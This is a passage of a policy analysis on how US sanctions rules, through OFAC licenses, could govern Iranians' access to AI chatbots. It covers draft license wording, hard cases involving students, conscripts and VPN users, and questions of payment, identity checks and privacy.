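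The ban would also affect products that Iranians may lawfully use today. Messaging apps, browsers and email services increasingly rely on hosted models to translate messages or suggest replies. A strict ban would force their makers to remove these features for Iranians or withdraw the products from Iran.

### Whether a company could apply the rule

A company can easily comply with the current rules by blocking Iran. To serve Iranians, it has to judge each product against a license that does not mention AI.

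Under the information rule, the company would need to distinguish answers from services, but it would not need to identify its chat users. A chatbot that explains a spreadsheet formula gives an answer. If it then opens the user's file and corrects 400 cells, it has arguably provided a service. Companies increasingly combine these functions in one product, so they would have to switch off some tools for Iranian accounts.

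The consumer license requires a company to know who its users are, which is difficult when most of them have free accounts. Under the present license, if a free chatbot counts as a communication service, the company does not have to separate ordinary officials from other users, although it must still exclude other blocked persons. A consumer license that banned all official use could therefore increase screening costs for a company that wanted to offer only a free service.

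Under the tiered license, the company would mainly look at what users ask for, which it already has reason to do everywhere. But safeguards can fail, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. OFAC would have to decide whether a single failure puts the company in violation, or whether it is in violation only if it didn't maintain reasonable safeguards.

A full bar on access is simple to write but hard to obey completely. If companies were strictly liable for every user in Iran who connected through a VPN, they could protect themselves only by checking where all their customers lived, including Americans. A bar that applied only when a company knew or had reason to know that a user was in Iran would be manageable and close to what companies do now.

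### Whether companies would respond

Some companies responded to earlier licenses, but slowly. Access Now's *Safeguarding digital rights in U.S. and emerging sanctions regimes* (2023) reports that after OFAC issued General License D in 2013, Google and Apple made more products available in Iran, including their app stores, but only months later and after the election. Payment processors and some web hosts, including Bluehost, remained unwilling to provide services. By 2021, the National Iranian American Council listed Apple's store among the services that had left Iran, so access gained under a license may not last.

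The next license, General License D-1, also had mixed results. PAAIA credited it with bringing products from companies such as Apple and Netflix to Iranians. But the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Treasury’s New General License D2 Advances Internet Freedom in Iran* (2022), a joint statement with PAAIA, complained that companies had refused to supply even products clearly legal under D-1. It called on the US government to persuade them to offer these products.

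Access Now offers one reason for the delay. In early 2015, it and other groups asked the Treasury for an internet license for Crimea. They warned that a license has less effect once companies have blocked a region, because restoring service requires "costly changes to engineering platforms" for an uncertain profit. OFAC issued the license that May, the year after Russia annexed Crimea. AI companies excluded Iran from the start, so any license for them would also come after the blocks were in place.

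Large penalties also affect how companies interpret a permission. Access Now cites the $1.2 billion penalty against ZTE, a Chinese equipment maker, as a reason for banks' caution about Iran. But ZTE pleaded guilty to sending goods to Iran, so its case is a poor guide to the risk of offering a licensed chatbot. Berger describes a closer case, in which OFAC fined a Swiss technology firm $7.8 million after it used servers in the United States for part of a lost-baggage program it provided to Iranian airlines. The program was ordinary, but providing it was unlawful because the airlines were blacklisted.

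That case helps explain why the consumer license might disappoint its supporters. The license would clearly permit service to the student, but the company would still risk a penalty for serving the wrong customer. The information rule would remove that risk for chat answers. It would also remove the need for most screening, which was the largest certain cost in the earlier example of an AI company in Iran. The tiered license falls between the two because it would settle whether ordinary products are allowed, but the company would still have to exclude most blocked persons. None of the rules would change the security and competition concerns that Anthropic gives for refusing to serve China.

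### How long a rule would last

OFAC can withdraw permissions quickly. On June 22, 2026, it issued General License X, which allowed the production and sale of Iranian oil. It soon replaced this with a wind-down license that expired on July 17, according to Paul, Weiss' *OFAC Temporarily Authorizes Certain Iranian Oil Transactions* (2026). An oil trader who relied on the first license had 25 days to make deals and wind them down. The licenses that OFAC suspended in August and September had been in place much longer, but their users got only about two weeks to stop.

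The ability to act quickly helps the government. If Iranian hackers found a harmful use for an open service, OFAC could close the service before they had built much around it. But sudden closures also hurt ordinary users. The National Iranian American Council complained, in a statement that Asia Times quotes, that the August suspensions cut Iranians off from English proficiency exams, which many foreign universities require.

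Access takes longer to restore than to cut off. Syrians waited more than 15 months after the Treasury issued its license before Gemini became available. If OFAC imposed a full bar on Iran and lifted it after a year, Iranians could therefore be without access for considerably longer.

The information rule could last the longest, depending on who adopted it. If OFAC adopted it in an FAQ, a later official could quickly rewrite the FAQ. OFAC changed its reading of the exemption for edited manuscripts within ten months in 2003 and 2004. A court ruling that the statute protects chatbot answers would be much harder to undo, because OFAC could not overrule it.

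Without Congress, OFAC can keep the present position or adopt the consumer license, the tiered license or the information rule, though only Congress could make the information rule permanent by putting it in the statute. A full bar might require legislation, because the president cannot use IEEPA to restrict exempt information. If courts decided that some AI answers were exempt, only Congress could ban them, within the limits of the First Amendment.

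Congress has supported communication licenses for Iran before but did not require them. In January 2018 the House voted 415 to 2 for a resolution that encouraged the administration to speed up licenses for communications technology. Al-Monitor (2018) reports that the resolution's backers included Ed Royce and Eliot Engel, the senior Republican and Democrat on the foreign affairs committee, who both enthusiastically supported sanctions on Iran. The resolution was not binding, and OFAC did not replace License D-1 until September 2022.

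### Sample wording and four hard cases

The consumer license is the most difficult of the five to draft because so much depends on who the user is. Its central paragraph might read:

> A US person may provide an individual in Iran with free or paid access to an AI assistant that is available to the general public on standard terms. This section does not authorize access if the provider knows or has reason to know that the individual is a blocked person or will use the assistant on behalf of one, including the Government of Iran. It also does not authorize programming interfaces or tasks that an agent performs on computer systems.

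A state university counts as part of the Iranian government. A student there who uses a chatbot to revise for an exam acts for herself, but a professor who uses it to prepare a lecture arguably acts for the university, and a doctoral student who also teaches may do both. A university email address would give the company reason to suspect official use, so a cautious company would reject all such addresses and exclude the students it was trying to reach.

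OFAC could solve this by declaring that study, teaching and published research are not government use, except at universities it has blocked by name. But some scientists with links to weapons programs would then qualify for access. Export controls on knowingly helping such programs would still apply to the company, but it might not recognize a scientist's link to one.

Military service is compulsory for most Iranian men, and some conscripts serve in the Revolutionary Guards, which the US has blocked and lists as a terrorist organization. A conscript who practices English in the barracks is using the assistant for himself, but if he drafts a duty roster for his commander, he is using it for the Guards. The sample wording separates these uses correctly, but the company cannot tell them apart because it sees only an account.

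The conscript might also mention his unit in a conversation. The company would then know that he serves in the Guards but not whether a given request is for his private use. OFAC could add that compulsory service is not by itself a reason to refuse someone. That might not satisfy the company's lawyers, because an OFAC license cannot waive the separate criminal law against supporting terrorist organizations.

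The license plainly excludes a clerk at a state-owned bank who uses a chatbot to draft letters to customers, as is presumably intended. A customer who pays for a chatbot with that bank's card is a harder case, because the license permits paid access but American banks still may not debit or credit an Iranian account. Unless OFAC also dealt with payment, permission for paid access would be of little use to most Iranians.

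The bank's case also shows how a measure against a state body can affect the public. According to the Fars report that Gooya News relayed in October 2026, Iranians had recently lost access to some of the certificates that websites use to encrypt connections, which disrupted banking for ordinary customers. Fars is close to the Iranian state and gave no details, but the effect is plausible because people whose wages go into a state bank depend on its website.

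The last hard case is a user who hides their location. The sample license applies to people who are actually in Iran, so a private user there whose VPN points to Frankfurt qualifies even if the company never learns where they are. A ministry employee using the same VPN does not qualify, but the company is protected if it had no reason to know. It has no protection if the user is in North Korea, because the license applies only to Iran. The company might also worry that the VPN itself gives it reason to know that something is wrong.

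Two more sentences would repair much of this:

> Use for study, teaching or published research at a public university that is not blocked by name does not count as use on behalf of the Government of Iran. Neither does private use by a person in compulsory military service. A user's hidden location does not by itself give a provider reason to know that a use is unauthorized. A provider need not read conversations to look for unauthorized use.

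The final clause protects users' privacy, but it would also let some officials escape notice. Anthropic linked Iranian propaganda staff to their institutions partly because the staff had told Claude where they worked. Under the revised wording, a company could still investigate abuse and would have to act on what it found, but OFAC could not penalize it for failing to search every chat for a user's employer.

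The tiered license would reduce most of these difficulties. A professor could lawfully use a free chatbot for either her university's work or her own. The hard questions would instead be about which tier a use belongs to, such as whether a request to fix a bug in a login page is routine programming or security work.

### Comfort letters and safe harbors

Jafarbeklou proposes comfort letters in which OFAC would promise not to penalize a company. The letters would cover free development and scientific tools and address compliance officers' concerns about technology with military uses. In *Lack of Access to Tech Products Blocks Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021), the Center for Human Rights in Iran likewise asked the Biden administration to counter a "climate of fear" with assurances about lawful sales.

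OFAC can write letters quickly and without new regulation. But letters favor companies with lawyers in Washington, and competitors may never learn what OFAC promised. Publishing the letters would fix that, but would make it harder for OFAC to tailor them. Few companies would build an Iranian service on a private assurance after watching OFAC suspend published licenses.

In return for a safe harbor, OFAC might ask an AI company to:

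- compare the names of paying customers with the sanctions list;
- refuse connections from network addresses that it knows belong to excluded government bodies;
- close an account promptly when it learns that a blocked person is using it.

OFAC would not seek a penalty if a blocked person still got through after a company had completed a published list of checks. Jafarbeklou identifies the lack of such protection as one reason companies adopt the most restrictive reading of the law. However, some blocked persons would use the service without consequence for the company. Evaders could also learn from the list what to avoid, and a company that had completed it would have less reason to look further. OFAC could reduce both problems by withholding protection from companies that ignored obvious warnings, though each exception would make the protection less certain.

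### Payment

The Center for Human Rights in Iran also proposed that OFAC designate financial channels through which Iranians could pay for permitted products. These channels would help with both subscriptions and the start-up's bill for a programming interface. At least one bank would have to be willing to handle the payments, and the August 2026 measures made that less likely. A foreign bank can now lose its access to American banks if it knowingly handles significant transactions with Iran's technology sector, as Davis Polk explains. A single $20 subscription would probably not count as significant, but a bank that collected thousands of them would want written protection from the Treasury.

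Cryptocurrency is not an easy substitute. In June 2026 the US imposed sanctions on Iran's largest cryptocurrency platform. Zarghami reports in *US Sanctions On Iran's Largest Cryptocurrency Platform Could Hurt Ordinary Iranians* that experts are concerned businesses and private users would suffer. A US AI company could hardly accept payments from a platform that its own government had blocked.

Gift subscriptions might be the easiest solution. A cousin in Toronto could pay the company directly for a user in Iran, and no money would leave Iran. OFAC would need to confirm that this is payment for a licensed service and not a remittance, because it has suspended the license for personal remittances. Even while it was in force, that license excluded payments to support a family business, as Davis Polk notes, so it would not have covered a relative paying for a start-up's access. Gifts would help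 only Iranians who know someone abroad, and they would leave a record linking the user to that person.

### Identity checks and user records

A company that must exclude officials could not do so reliably by asking every Iranian for an identity document. A national identity card shows a person's name and date of birth, but not whether they work for a ministry. The company could check the name against the sanctions list, but common names would produce many false matches.

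Suppose a million Iranians use an assistant and 500 of them are blocked persons. A name check catches 90 percent of the blocked users, or 450, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, or 9,995. Only about 4 percent of the flagged accounts would belong to blocked persons. These figures are invented, but with so few blocked persons among so many users, even a fairly accurate check would mostly stop people who are not blocked, and they would have to send more documents or give up.

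Dissidents have the most to lose from such a system. A company that kept copies of identity cards with saved chats would have a list of Iranians who use an American service and what they wrote. Iranian state hackers would have good reason to steal it. One of the Iranian security units that Anthropic described claimed to have profiled thousands of people, and a stolen database could give it much of the information it needs for such profiles.

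An identity check could exclude dissidents the license was meant to help, since many would sensibly refuse to hand over a document. It could also admit some officials the license was meant to stop, if they used false identities. A VPN would still hide a dissident's location from the company, but it would offer little protection once the company had their name.

Companies could limit the danger by checking documents only when they have a specific reason, deleting the copy afterward, and storing the result separately from the conversations. But OFAC has ten years to bring a case under IEEPA, so a company's lawyers will want evidence that it carried out its checks. OFAC could resolve this conflict by accepting a dated note that an account passed, without the document or the name. Investigators would then find it harder to trace an official who had wrongly passed the check.

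Public reporting carries less risk for users. RIPE NCC, the Dutch-based organization that distributes internet addresses in Europe and neighboring regions, publishes quarterly reports on how sanctions affect its work, a practice that Access Now recommends to technology companies. An AI company could publish how many accounts it closed for sanctions reasons and how many users won an appeal. These totals would help OFAC see whether a rule was affecting officials or students, and could be published without identifying anyone.

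The choice of rule determines how many people face identity checks. The information rule would require none for chat. The consumer license would push companies to check everyone, although a well-drafted safe harbor could limit name checks to paying customers. Under the tiered license, a company could ask users to identify themselves only before giving them access to security or biological functions, so the student and the journalist could stay anonymous to the company if they used the free version.

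Even the tiered license needs an exception for dissidents who suspect spyware on their phones, because they need a security tool and have unusually strong reasons not to give their names. OFAC already permits antivirus software for Iranians, and the license could likewise let users scan their own phones without approval. They would still need approval to search for unknown flaws in other systems, where an attacker could use the results.
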